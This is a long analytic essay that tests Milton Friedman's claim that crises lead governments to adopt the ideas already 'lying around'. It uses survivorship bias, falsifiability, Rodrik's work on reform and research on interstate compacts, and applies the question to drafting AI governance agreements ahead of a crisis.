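# Testing the claim that crises adopt the ideas already "lying around": survivorship bias, unfalsifiability and evidence

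## The claim that crises adopt the ideas "lying around"

The lying-around thesis is the claim that a crisis makes major policy change possible and that the proposals already available determine what governments adopt. The name comes from a remark by the American economist Milton Friedman. People of very different politics repeat the thesis as a reason to write proposals long before anyone in power wants them. A crisis here means an event or worsening situation that people widely treat as requiring urgent action, such as a banking collapse or a terrorist attack.

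The thesis is plausible, and its supporters can name striking cases, but two problems make it hard to test. People remember the prepared ideas that governments adopted and forget the others, which is survivorship bias. The usual wording is also so loose that it may fit any outcome, which would make the thesis unfalsifiable.

### Friedman's passage

Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) grew out of lectures that he gave in 1956, and it argues for free markets and limited government. The University of Chicago Press reissued the book in 1982 with a new preface, and the famous passage stands there. The original preface does not contain it. Wrong dates circulate all the same. UNDP's *Quote Milton Friedman*, a page from the United Nations Development Programme, gives 1962. Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), a post by the writer Cory Doctorow, gives 1972. (Doctorow calls Friedman a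 monster and thinks he was right about this.)

The date affects how one reads the remark. Had Friedman written it in 1962, it would have been a forecast by an economist whom most fellow intellectuals regarded as an eccentric. He wrote it in 1982, looking back after Ronald Reagan's 1980 election victory, which he took as a sign of how far opinion had moved.

In the preface, Friedman asks what use a book like his can have when governments mostly carry on as they are. His answer makes three assertions without distinguishing them.

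The first is that "only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change". This makes a crisis necessary for real change but leaves open how many crises pass and change nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom issarice quotes in *Having "ideas that are lying around"*, disputes even this much. He holds that reasonable proposals get their best hearing when things are going well and the public is calm.

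Friedman next claims that once the crisis arrives, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". "Depend" could mean that governments choose only from the existing stock of ideas, a bold claim, or that the stock has some influence on them, which hardly anyone would deny. Friedman also gives no rule for which idea governments will adopt when several rivals are available, as they normally are.

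The last assertion is practical advice that the advocate's job is to develop alternatives and "keep them alive and available until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". This follows from the other two assertions only if the advocate's work makes an idea more available than it would have been anyway, and if that extra availability raises the chance of adoption enough to justify the effort.

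Friedman claimed less influence for himself than many who quote him do. He credited the change in opinion to experience, including the Vietnam War, inflation and high taxes, rather than to books. He also reported that of fourteen government activities his book had called unjustified, only one, the peacetime draft, had ended. On many of the others, policy had moved further from his principles. That is a poor result for the best-known statement of the thesis, but the list is limited evidence because Friedman did not match its items to particular crises, and an activity to abolish is not the same as a worked-out proposal.

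The claim also predates Friedman. Boettke (2020), in *The Reception of Free To Choose*, finds a version in an 1845 essay by John Stuart Mill. Mill held that ideas fade when circumstances do not suit them, that opportunities are wasted when no ideas are available, and that change can be rapid when ideas and circumstances match. Unlike Friedman's sentence, Mill's version specifies two ways change can fail.

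### Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists usually discuss this subject in terms John Kingdon introduced in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon studied the US federal government and, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, interviewed more than 240 participants, mainly in transport and health policy. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe his model as three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next. In the policy stream, officials, academics, congressional staff and lobbyists work on solutions, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in the national mood change what policymakers are willing to do. A policy window is a short period in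 which the three streams can come together, giving a proposal an unusually good chance of adoption. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" wait for such a period with a solution ready.

Kingdon agrees with Friedman that solutions have to exist beforehand, because attention moves on before anyone can design one from scratch. But their accounts differ in ways that matter for a test. Kingdon treats a crisis as only one of the things that can open a policy window; a change of government may open one without any disaster. Most windows also close before anyone exploits them, as Cairney and Zahariadis note, so an open window does not make policy change likely.

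Being available takes more work in Kingdon's account too. Most solutions go through a long "softening", in which specialists revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. A finished text that nobody outside its author's office has debated has not been through this process. Competition between proposals can also do harm. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarising Kingdon, lists the failure of any single alternative to emerge as one reason a window closes. The order of events is also less fixed than in Friedman's version, where an idea goes unused until a crisis comes. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers already know of a solution.

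### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that got through some selection. The standard illustration features Abraham Wald, a mathematician who, like Friedman, belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular story, the military noticed that returning bombers had many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and planned to armour the fuselage. Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

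In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman compared this story with the documents. Eight technical items by Wald survive. Five deal with a plane's chance of surviving a given number of hits, and one with the vulnerability of its different sections. Wald doesn't advise the military on armour in any of them. Casselman later added a postscript that restores part of the story. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group's research, had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes, and that Wald, assuming that hits fell evenly over the planes, devised ways to estimate which parts were really vulnerable. So the reasoning is Wald's, but there is no source for the confrontation with the officers. *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, by Liu, quotes Cameron Moll, who made the familiar picture of an aircraft covered in red dots for his talks around 2005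 by drawing invented dots on an aircraft outline.

Wald's actual method shows what correcting for survivorship bias requires. In the worked example that Casselman reproduces, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. The returning planes carry 102 hits between them, none of them fatal, so someone who looked only at these planes might conclude that enemy fire was harmless.

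Now assume that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes and, as a first approximation, that a plane survives each hit with the same probability, *q*. The planes that return with two hits are then a fraction *q*² of the planes that would have shown two hits if the bullets had done no damage. Dividing 20 by *q*² recovers the full number. The same correction for every row must account for all 80 planes that took fire, which is the 400 that flew minus the 320 that came back untouched:

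32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 per cent chance of bringing the plane down. To work this out, Wald needed to know how many planes had taken off, as well as the data on the holes.

Supporters of the lying-around thesis seldom have the equivalent number. One example is gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the first essay in a series on how AI-policy advocates might prepare for a crisis. It argues that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people almost entirely determine what crisis legislation contains, and it cites three American cases. The 2008 bank rescue built on a three-page draft the Treasury had written months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The PATRIOT Act took up surveillance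 proposals that predated the attacks of September 11, 2001.

All three became law. The essay names no proposal that was ready in 2001 or 2008 but was not adopted, so its list would look the same whether nine in ten ready proposals succeed or one in a hundred. The essay does present the value of preparation as a hypothesis to test. It also acknowledges that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, which makes them weaker evidence for advocates outside government.

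### Unfalsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. He often contrasted Albert Einstein's theory of gravity with the work of the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 could have shown that it did not. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both, because each man needed to prove to himself that he dared to do it. Adler's followers saw this ability to explain opposite behaviour as a strength of the theory, but Popper thought it was a weakness.

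An unfalsifiable statement may still be true, and it may even be good advice. But the cases that fit it don't support it, because every case would have fitted. Popper added that people can make a testable theory unfalsifiable by reinterpreting it each time a prediction fails.

The repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain, shows how the lying-around thesis can fall into this condition. In a later essay on the website of the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), Milton and Rose Friedman write that the repeal in 1846 is generally taken to mark the final triumph of Adam Smith's free-trade ideas, "after a 70-year delay". In their account, the Napoleonic Wars both held the process back, through high government spending and restrictions on trade, and supplied the "catalytic crisis" it needed.

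This may be good history, but it gives the thesis little support. If Parliament had dropped the tariffs in 1816, the wars would have counted as the crisis that caused the change, and if it had kept them until 1900, the idea would still have been "lying around", only for longer. The account gives no date by which Smith's idea would have failed, and no rule for telling a crisis that opens the way for an idea from one that blocks it. Friedman's phrase "actual or perceived" makes the thesis even harder to test, since after almost any reform one can find somebody who had perceived a crisis. The economist Dani Rodrik raised a similar objection to the claim that economic crises cause reform.

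### Why the answer matters for AI agreements

People who draft international agreements on AI in advance use the thesis to justify their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains annotated treaty language for governments to use if they decide that superintelligence is dangerous. Its drafters describe many of their numerical thresholds as guesses. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks for use in an AI crisis. A memo from early 2026, *You (yes, you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, says many people in the field simply assume a crisis will one day make their policies possible, and recommends that every AI organisation keep a detailed plan and update it twice a year.

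These advocates do not all rely on the same claim. *Best practices already exist* claims that a crisis "only converts if the ground is prepared", which makes preparation a necessary condition. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further and argues that early preparation can make a political window more likely to open. That argument is closer to Kingdon's than to Friedman's, and evidence that governments turn to existing texts once a crisis has begun would not support it.

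Lawyers and researchers who spend time drafting could instead be pressing for laws now or getting to know the officials who will make decisions in a crisis. Much of that time is misspent if ready texts seldom decide what governments do. If they often do, the quality of the texts matters a great deal, because a government in a hurry can adopt a bad idea as easily as a good one. The checklist memo illustrates this with the aftermath of September 11, when the US government turned old reports on intelligence reform into law and also drew on past history in settling on Iraq as an enemy.

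A test has to begin with the claim's wording, because a claim that no outcome could contradict can't be tested. The next steps are to work out what adopted ideas alone can and cannot show, list all the proposals that existed before a crisis, and grade how ready each one was. The choice of crises comes after that and has to include some that changed nothing. Large statistical studies can show how often crises lead to policy change, but not what a government would have done without the prepared text, so that question needs separate treatment. These steps make it possible to score the AI proposals written before the incidents of 2026 and to decide how much to spend on writing more.

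## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

Economists ran into this difficulty in the 1990s with a belief much like Friedman's. A debt crisis spread through much of the developing world after 1982, and over the following years one government after another dropped import controls, sold state companies and cut its deficit. Most people who wrote about these reforms concluded that the crisis had caused them. Rodrik (1996) reviewed their work in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* and thought they might well be right, but he objected that they had stated the idea in a way that hardly any evidence could contradict.

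### Rodrik's objections

The belief that reform comes after crisis is close to a tautology. Politicians take up reform when they think current policies are failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failing policy. Rodrik wrote that reform after a crisis is therefore no more surprising than "smoke following fire". Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change has the same problem. If "crisis" means whatever convinces a government that its old policy has failed, Friedman was saying only that governments keep their policies until they stop believing in them.

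Rodrik also called the belief "virtually nonfalsifiable". When a country in crisis did not reform, writers commonly explained that the crisis had not yet become "severe enough". Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, for example, was briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987 and failed to get President Sarney's support for a package of fiscal measures. He said this was because people did not yet see the crisis as serious. He may be right, but nobody could have used this explanation in 1987 to predict what Sarney would do.

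The inflation figures Rodrik collected show how much the phrase can cover. Before governments stabilised the economy, annual inflation was 23,455 per cent in Bolivia, 12,378 per cent in Peru, 2,103 per cent in Brazil, 159 per cent in Mexico and 16 per cent in India. He asked why South Korea's politicians changed course at the slightest hint of trouble, while Brazil's first went to the brink of hyperinflation several times. Citing work by John Williamson and Stephan Haggard, he also noted that Australia, Colombia and Portugal had reformed without a crisis.

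One model he discusses is easier to test than "severe enough". In Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's "war of attrition" (1991), every group in society wants another group to bear the cost of ending the crisis, so each holds out. The more unequal the burden they expect, the longer they wait. A researcher can estimate how unequal a society is before a crisis begins, predict which countries will delay, and then check whether the prediction was wrong.

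Rodrik's remaining objection, the one most relevant to ideas "lying around", is that one can predict little about the form of a response just from knowing that a crisis has struck. Latin American governments had to bring their budgets under control, but they also cut tariffs, overhauled industrial policy and privatised on a large scale. In his view, the old trade and industrial policies had done little to cause the crisis. Cutting tariffs almost surely made stabilisation harder, partly because it reduced government revenue.

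Rodrik's explanation starts with the advice these governments received. Many economists had lumped the old policies together and blamed them all, and so had the World Bank, which he considered the most important channel for economic ideas to developing countries. Experts had a programme ready, and governments adopted parts of it that the emergency did not require. This seems to fit the lying-around thesis, but Rodrik was explaining the reforms after they had happened, and he included the advice as part of his explanation without testing its role.

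The rest of his explanation concerns packaging. He used a rough index, the number of pesos a reform moves between groups for every peso it adds to total income. For abolishing a tariff, the index is about 1/(*s* × *e* × *t*), where *t* is the tariff, *s* is the share of the affected imports in domestic consumption, and *e* measures how strongly demand for imports responds to price. With a tariff of 50 per cent, a share of 0.2 and a response of 2, the index is 1/(0.2 × 2 × 0.5) = 5. Five pesos change hands for each peso gained, so the losers have good reason to fight. If the government puts the tariff cut into the same package as measures that end a runaway inflation and raise everyone's income by 10 per cent, the gains are much larger and the index drops well below one. Interest groups that wanted only the stabilisation could not have it without the tariff cut.

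This gives the thesis a testable mechanism, which depends on a crisis that hurts nearly everyone. If governments attach unrelated proposals just as often to emergency measures that benefit only a few people, this kind of packaging is not the explanation.

### A version that could fail

In *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), Allan Drazen and William Easterly made the crisis half of the claim, that crises cause reform, testable. They asked whether countries in very bad conditions later do better than countries in moderately bad ones, a pattern known as a crossover. If crises cause reform, this pattern should appear, because governments act when facing disaster but put up with a chronic, milder problem.

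Countries that started with extremely high inflation later had lower inflation than countries that started with moderately high rates. The black market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street price of foreign currency, followed the same pattern. But countries with very large deficits or very poor economic growth did not later do better on those measures than countries whose figures were only fairly bad.

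A simple fall from a very high rate would have shown very little. Extreme values tend to drift back towards the average whatever anyone does, because some of what made them extreme was temporary. In the standard description of this drift, the expected later value is

average + *r* × (starting value − average)

where *r* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the excess persists. Suppose, for illustration, that average inflation is 10 per cent and *r* is 0.3. A country that starts at 600 per cent should then arrive at about 187 per cent, and one that starts at 70 per cent at about 28 per cent. Both rates have fallen a long way, but the country that started higher is still higher. The same holds for any *r* above zero, and at zero the two countries merely tie. To change places they need something more than the ordinary drift.

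The repair also limits when a believer can use the excuse that a crisis was not severe enough. The excuse is still available for a country with moderately high inflation. But if countries with extreme inflation had gone on to do worse than the moderate ones, the believer would have had to claim that even extreme inflation was too mild, and to name a level that would be severe enough. The results for deficits and growth show that the test can go against the claim.

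Its weakness is that it uses one variable, inflation, to measure both the crisis and the reform. Inflation can fall without any real reform, for instance because people have abandoned the currency and trade in dollars. Very high inflation may end this way when moderate inflation does not, which would produce a crossover even if the government did nothing. Reform can also happen without showing up in inflation. India's trouble in 1991 was a shortage of foreign exchange, so a researcher who looked only at its 16 per cent inflation would have missed the crisis and most of the reform. Later statistical studies measure crises and reforms separately.

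Drazen and Easterly tested a claim about crises that did not require them to ask which proposals anyone had prepared. The lying-around thesis needs the same treatment, but for more terms. Three of its terms are loose ("crisis", "real change" and "lying around"), and Friedman did not say how much time could pass between the crisis and the change.

### What counts as a crisis

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong for people who want to influence policy in Washington, shows how the loose terms affect an argument. Its main claim is that most policy change outside the Overton window (the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme) comes from advocates who skilfully exploit a crisis. The author accepts Friedman's framing "at about 90% strength" and doubts that *only* crises can produce change, but has struggled to find good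 counterexamples.

A commenter offered the Trump administration as a counterexample, because it was making many changes that had been outside the Overton window and the commenter could see no immediate crisis behind them. The commenter also noted that one can always find a crisis in the "trivial sense" that failing to do something important is itself a crisis. Defending the thesis this way makes it true by definition.

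Friedman's words "actual or perceived" make it easy to explain away counterexamples. A participant in a discussion of AI on the Effective Altruism Forum listed cases in which governments had responded strongly to a threat, sometimes before any harm had occurred. The list included asteroid tracking and the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened computers when the year 2000 arrived. If a crisis requires actual damage, the work on Y2K was a large effort that no crisis caused. If a warning is enough, Y2K was a perceived crisis and fits Friedman's claim. A test can use either definition, but the researcher has to choose one before seeing which helps the claim.

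The difficulty is worse for near misses, which AI-policy writers call "warning shots". The essayist Gwern points out that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether an event was a warning or a minor bug. If people agree to call an event a warning shot only after governments have acted on it, warning shots will always appear to work.

A better approach is to identify the event by its own features. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a useful warning as timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. A researcher can use dates to check whether the event was sudden, and forecasts from the time to check whether it was unexpected. Newspaper coverage or polls can show whether it was visceral, meaning that it made an impression. Timeliness is less suitable because it depends on whether an effective response was still possible, which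 people may not know until much later.

A usable rule might count an event as a crisis if it killed more than a stated number of people, cost more than a stated sum, or led the front pages of three named newspapers on seven of the fourteen days after it. For a slow deterioration, the rule needs a threshold in a regularly published figure, such as inflation. The exact numbers matter less than whether someone who doesn't know what the government did next could use them to draw up the list.

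Such a list also lets researchers fairly test the post's more modest claim. One counterexample is enough to refute "only a crisis" but not "most". If 90 per cent strength means that nine major changes in ten follow a crisis, a researcher can count them. The count needs a baseline because crises are common. Suppose that 70 per cent of all months fall within two years of some listed crisis. About 70 per cent of major changes would then follow a crisis by chance, and only a share well above that would support the claim.

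### What counts as real change

The Overton window gives defenders of the thesis another way to argue in a circle. If a government makes a bold change in quiet times, a defender can reply that the idea must already have been inside the window, or the government could not have adopted it without a crisis. This reply has the same flaw as saying that a crisis was "not severe enough", but it reclassifies the policy instead of the crisis. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording where a proposal stands before the crisis, for example by checking whether either main party's platform contains it or whether a committee has ever passed it.

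The claim also has to specify how large a change must be to count. After COVID-19, the Biden administration's Build Back Better plan included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but this money was later dropped. A participant in the same forum discussion objected that Congress seemed to have approved other preparedness money, perhaps half a billion or two billion dollars, and called this a significant win. Whether the pandemic produced "real change" in preparedness therefore depends on whether a fifteenth of the original sum is enough.

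The direction of change also matters. According to Rodrik, the typical first response to the debt crisis was to tighten the old restrictions. Even Chile, which had opened its economy in the 1970s, began by raising its import tariff. Some of these changes were large, but they went in the opposite direction from the reforms later credited to the crisis.

A rule for deciding whether a proposal was adopted should specify the legal instrument and the minimum content. A researcher can list the proposal's three or four central provisions before the crisis and count it as adopted only if a law, treaty or binding order contains most of them. A speech, a commission of inquiry or a smaller programme on the same subject would not count, even if the proposal's supporters welcomed it.

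### What counts as lying around

If "lying around" is read loosely, the claim is always true, because a historian can find an old speech, a foreign law or an academic article that resembles whatever a government does in an emergency. A test therefore has to require a text that is dated before the crisis began and detailed enough for officials to enact with little further drafting. Judging whether a text is detailed enough requires a separate scale.

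The post's examples show why it isn't enough for an idea to predate a crisis. The post cites the income support programmes of the COVID-19 pandemic, which for some months came close to giving Americans a universal basic income. People had argued about a basic income for decades, so the idea was available. But Congress may not have taken its programmes from anyone's prepared text, and the post does not trace where they came from. If officials wrote them from scratch in March 2020, the example supports the claim that crises make large changes possible, but counts against the claim that those changes need ready proposals.

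The author also remarks that policies need not relate closely to the crisis behind them, and gives the example of US drug regulation after thalidomide. The drug caused birth defects, a safety problem, but the law Congress passed in 1962 also made companies prove that their drugs worked. Rodrik's packaging argument would explain such a case. But if any crisis can help any proposal pass, far more proposals count as failures. A researcher who counts the unrelated proposals that succeeded must also count those that failed. It is simpler to decide in advance which proposals address the crisis and leave out the rest.

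Towards its end, the post advises advocates to predict crises, write proposals that officials could implement, and publish both where people can find them later. This would help a test, because it would amount to a proposal register, a dated list fixed before the outcome and scored afterwards. But the author wants advocates to use this material differently, by letting the poor opportunities go, waiting for a good enough crisis, then saying "Called it" and producing a binder of proposals. That would leave a record of only the occasions that looked promising, whereas a register would have to include the others too.

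### How much time to allow

The argument over gain-of-function research shows how much a verdict can depend on dates. Scientists doing this research alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread, often to learn how it might evolve. Critics have long wanted governments to stop the riskiest experiments. That idea was available before COVID-19, and the US government paused its funding for some of this work between 2014 and 2017.

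In early 2021 Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, advised people around him to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research just after a pandemic had killed millions of people, they would not coordinate on AI after a warning either. Much of that research depended on public money and, as he saw it, had only a handful of enthusiasts behind it, whereas AI has enormous economic forces behind it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that, despite valiant effort, he and his allies had been able to do "approximately nothing".

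Some replies were about timing. One reader asked whether a restriction within the next year would change his mind, and added that policy takes forever. Another pointed out that activists in other fields expect to spend six to ten years on a significant law, and to fail many times along the way.

The US government did eventually act. Its new oversight policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. In the meantime, they were to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and end it for such work in China and other countries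 of concern. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came 441 days after the order, on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding of the dangerous research altogether.

The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic in March 2020. If the limit is three years, the proposal to stop funding this research counts as passed over, and Soares was right. If the limit is six years, the proposal succeeded, at least as a suspension, and if it is seven, the proposal succeeded as a prohibition.

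The verdict also depends on what counts as real change. In the NIH's statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described the policy as "for the first time, an explicit prohibition". Yet according to a footnote in the policy itself, Congress would still have to legislate to stop all such research in the United States, including work with private money. The policy only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from a University of Minnesota research centre, gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start. Soares had been writing about global bans or some equally impressive feat of coordination, so by his standard the proposal is still failing,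 because no government has delivered either.

A long time limit allows for slow lawmaking, but each extra year adds other possible causes. Between the pandemic and the order, Americans voted in two presidential elections. In the order, the White House cites COVID-19 as having revealed the risk, but it also blames the Biden administration for weak oversight and for funding research in China. A new president with a grievance against the last one is the kind of opening Kingdon described, and it can occur without a crisis. If the limit is long enough, every reform follows some disaster and some election, and no one can tell from the sequence which of them mattered.

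The period allowed for adoption has to be the same for every proposal, and the researcher has to fix it before looking at the results. Reporting the score at one, three and six years would be better than choosing a single limit, because readers could then see whether the conclusion depends on the limit. A proposal that a government has not adopted by a given date counts as passed over at that point, even if its supporters are still hopeful.

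### Four versions and what would refute them

Once its terms have fixed meanings, the lying-around thesis splits into at least four claims. People who cite Friedman tend to switch between them, and evidence against one may not count against another.

| Version | Observation that would refute it | Observation that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis is necessary for major change | A government makes a major change with no listed crisis in the set period before it | A crisis passes and nothing changes |
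| A ready proposal is necessary | A government answers a crisis with a major change for which no sufficiently detailed text existed when the crisis began | A government passes over a ready proposal |
| Readiness raises the odds | Across many crises, governments adopt ready proposals no more often than comparable proposals that nobody had worked out | One ready proposal fails, or one improvised measure succeeds |
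| The stock of ideas decides the content | The main provisions that governments adopt match nothing in the stock, or governments with the same stock choose between rival proposals according to who holds power | A government adopts nothing, so there is no content to explain |

The Trump administration example challenges the first version. That version is false if the commenter is right about even one major change and a list of crises compiled by a fixed rule includes none in the period before that change. The post's author has in effect already abandoned this version by doubting the word "only".

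Soares's example does not refute any of the four versions by itself. He was attacking the hope that a shocking enough event will make governments act sensibly, which treats a crisis as *sufficient* for change. Friedman never claimed that, though many people who wait for a warning shot seem to believe it. One participant in the discussion noted that nobody had given evidence of the "valiant effort", such as campaigns or policy papers. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether governments ignored a ready proposal or never received one. If there was a ready text, the example would count as one failure against the third version.

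For the second version, the post quotes Timothy Geithner, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the 2008 financial crisis and said of that time that "plan beats no plan". Taken literally, this supports readiness only when one side has a plan and the other has none. It doesn't help predict which plan will win when several groups have one, as one commenter on the post warned policymakers to expect. The fourth version addresses that question. Rodrik's account of Latin America gives it some support, because governments there adopted measures that the crisis did not call for and that their advisers had long recommended. But the same governments had first turned to tighter import controls, which were also "lying around". A full test would have to explain why they dropped one set of available ideas for the other.

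The second and third versions are easy to confuse. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a government adopts a ready proposal after a crisis, and *p*₀ the chance that it adopts a comparable proposal that nobody has worked out. If a ready proposal is necessary, *p*₀ is zero. If readiness raises the chance of adoption, *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. The claim of necessity may be less useful to someone deciding whether to devote a year to preparing a proposal, even though it sounds stronger. With *p*₁ at 1 per cent and *p*₀ at zero, readiness is necessary but raises the chance of adoption by only one percentage point. With *p*₁ at 30 per cent and *p*₀ at 20, readiness is not necessary but raises the chance by ten points. An advocate who proved that every emergency law had a prepared text behind it would have shown that *p*₀ is close to zero, but would still know nothing about *p*₁.

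### The reply that it is only a maxim

Many people who quote Friedman will object that he was advising advocates on how to spend their time, not stating a law of politics. A maxim can be useful despite its exceptions, just as a fire extinguisher is worth keeping even though some fires go out by themselves and others burn the house down anyway.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single counterexample settles the matter. An advocate doesn't have to defend the first two versions, since the advice can be good even if governments sometimes reform in calm times or improvise in a crisis. The advocate still has to defend the third, because advice to prepare is good only if preparing makes adoption more likely. *p*₁ must exceed *p*₀ because of the preparation itself, and by enough to make preparing a better use of the advocate's time than the alternatives. Trusting the advice therefore requires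 evidence that preparation has this effect.

Such evidence is needed because people who watched the same events have drawn opposite lessons from them, each sensible-sounding and backed by a story. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* concludes that advocates should wait for a crisis with proposals in hand, and that pressing officials for radical change beforehand may make them seem unserious. Soares concludes that advocates should pin less hope on governments altogether. A reader of his post who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain came away convinced that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected.

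A maxim can also be unfalsifiable in the way Rodrik described. The advice to pass up crises that are not quite good enough may be shrewd, but it lets an advocate explain away any failure by saying that this was not the right crisis. To rule that out, advocates have to write down before the next crisis which kinds of event they would act on, what they would propose, and by what date they would admit that the proposal had failed.

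## Why adopted ideas alone cannot show that preparation works

People who argue that ready proposals do better in a crisis usually start from laws that passed and look for the drafts behind them. This search misses the ready proposals that governments did not adopt, just as Wald's data missed the planes that did not return. Researchers have to find those proposals in another source.

### One crisis, two percentages

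Suppose a government adopts ten ideas during a crisis. Nine of them come from the 200 proposals that were ready when the crisis began. Ready proposals make up 90 per cent of the adopted ideas, but the government adopted only 4.5 per cent of the ready proposals.

An advocate deciding whether to spend a year on a draft needs the 4.5 per cent, because it estimates *p*₁, the chance that a government adopts a ready proposal. The 90 per cent is useful to a historian who wants to know where emergency laws come from, but people can easily quote it as if it answered the advocate's question.

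The 4.5 per cent also doesn't show whether readiness helped. The advocate would need *p*₀ as well, the chance of adoption for comparable ideas that nobody had worked out, and *p*₀ depends on how many such ideas there were. The table keeps the ten adopted ideas fixed and changes only the number of comparable ideas that nobody had worked out.

| | Many unready ideas | Few unready ideas |
|---|---|---|
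| Ready proposals | 200 | 200 |
| Ready proposals adopted | 9 | 9 |
| Unready ideas | 1,000 | 20 |
| Unready ideas adopted | 1 | 1 |
| Ready share of adopted ideas | 90% | 90% |
| *p*₁, adoption rate of ready proposals | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| *p*₀, adoption rate of unready ideas | 0.1% | 5% |
| *p*₁ divided by *p*₀ | 45 | 0.9 |

With 1,000 unready ideas, readiness looks 45 times better than unreadiness. With 20, it looks slightly worse. The success stories are the same nine in both columns, so no amount of detail about them could tell an advocate which column describes the real world. The reason is a simple identity:

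(ready ideas adopted ÷ unready ideas adopted) = (*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀) × (ready ideas ÷ unready ideas)

The left side is 9 in both columns. It equals 45 × 200/1,000 in one and 0.9 × 200/20 in the other. Someone who knows only the left side can't tell how much of it comes from the advantage of being ready and how much from the number of ready proposals.

In this example, readiness looks helpful if there are more than about 22 unready ideas. An advocate could reasonably guess that any capital city has more than that, but the result then depends on what counts as an idea. If every newspaper column counts, there may be 10,000 unready ideas and readiness looks 450 times better, though the nine drafts haven't changed. The ratio also depends on a single unready success. If the government had improvised one more measure from the same 1,000 ideas, the ratio would have dropped from 45 to 22.5.

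Even if the figure of 45 is right, the gain is only 4.4 percentage points, or four or five more adoptions for every 100 additional proposals drafted in full. Drafting may not have caused all of that gain, since people tend to write full drafts of ideas that already have backers.

### Compacts that few states joined

Looking only at successes can also give a wrong picture of *why* ideas succeed. Political scientists who study how policies spread between governments call this problem "pro-innovation bias". In the work covered by one review of the American states, researchers had mostly studied widely adopted policies. The review covered 23 policies, and on average just over 29 of the 50 states had adopted each one.

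In *Policy Diffusion and the Pro-Innovation Bias* (2016), Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues measured how leaving out failures affects the results. They needed a field where failures are recorded, so they chose interstate compacts, agreements on shared problems that the US Constitution allows states to make with each other. A state that joins a compact adopts an existing text, so a compact is close to a ready proposal in the sense used here.

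Drafting a compact did not guarantee that many states would join it. Of the 43 compacts open to the whole country, eight had 41 or more members, but 20 had ten or fewer. All 50 states entered the original compact on juveniles, while only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska joined one on insurance receivership. Five compacts had a single member and so had technically never come into effect.

The researchers used event history analysis, which follows each state until it joins a compact and estimates how various influences change its chance of joining. They compared all 43 compacts with the 19 that at least 20 states had joined, the kind of sample earlier researchers would have used.

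Looking only at the 19 successful compacts had made some influences on joining look too strong and others too weak. The effect of neighbouring states' decisions was more than twice as large among the 19 as in the full set of 43, and the effect of a compact's complexity was more than four times as large. But the number of states that had already joined, a rough measure of the chance to learn from others, had almost twice the effect in the full set. Help from a body such as the Council of State Governments in developing a compact made no observable difference among the 19, but it clearly raised the chance of joining among the 43.

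The result for the Council of State Governments is the most relevant to the lying-around thesis, because developing a text with an established organisation is a form of preparation. Someone who studied only the successful compacts would have concluded that this help was useless. This is probably because the help matters most in getting a compact past its first few members. Compacts with 20 members have all passed that stage, with or without help, so comparing them with each other can't show the benefit. Studying only successes can therefore hide a real advantage of preparation, as well as suggest one that doesn't exist.

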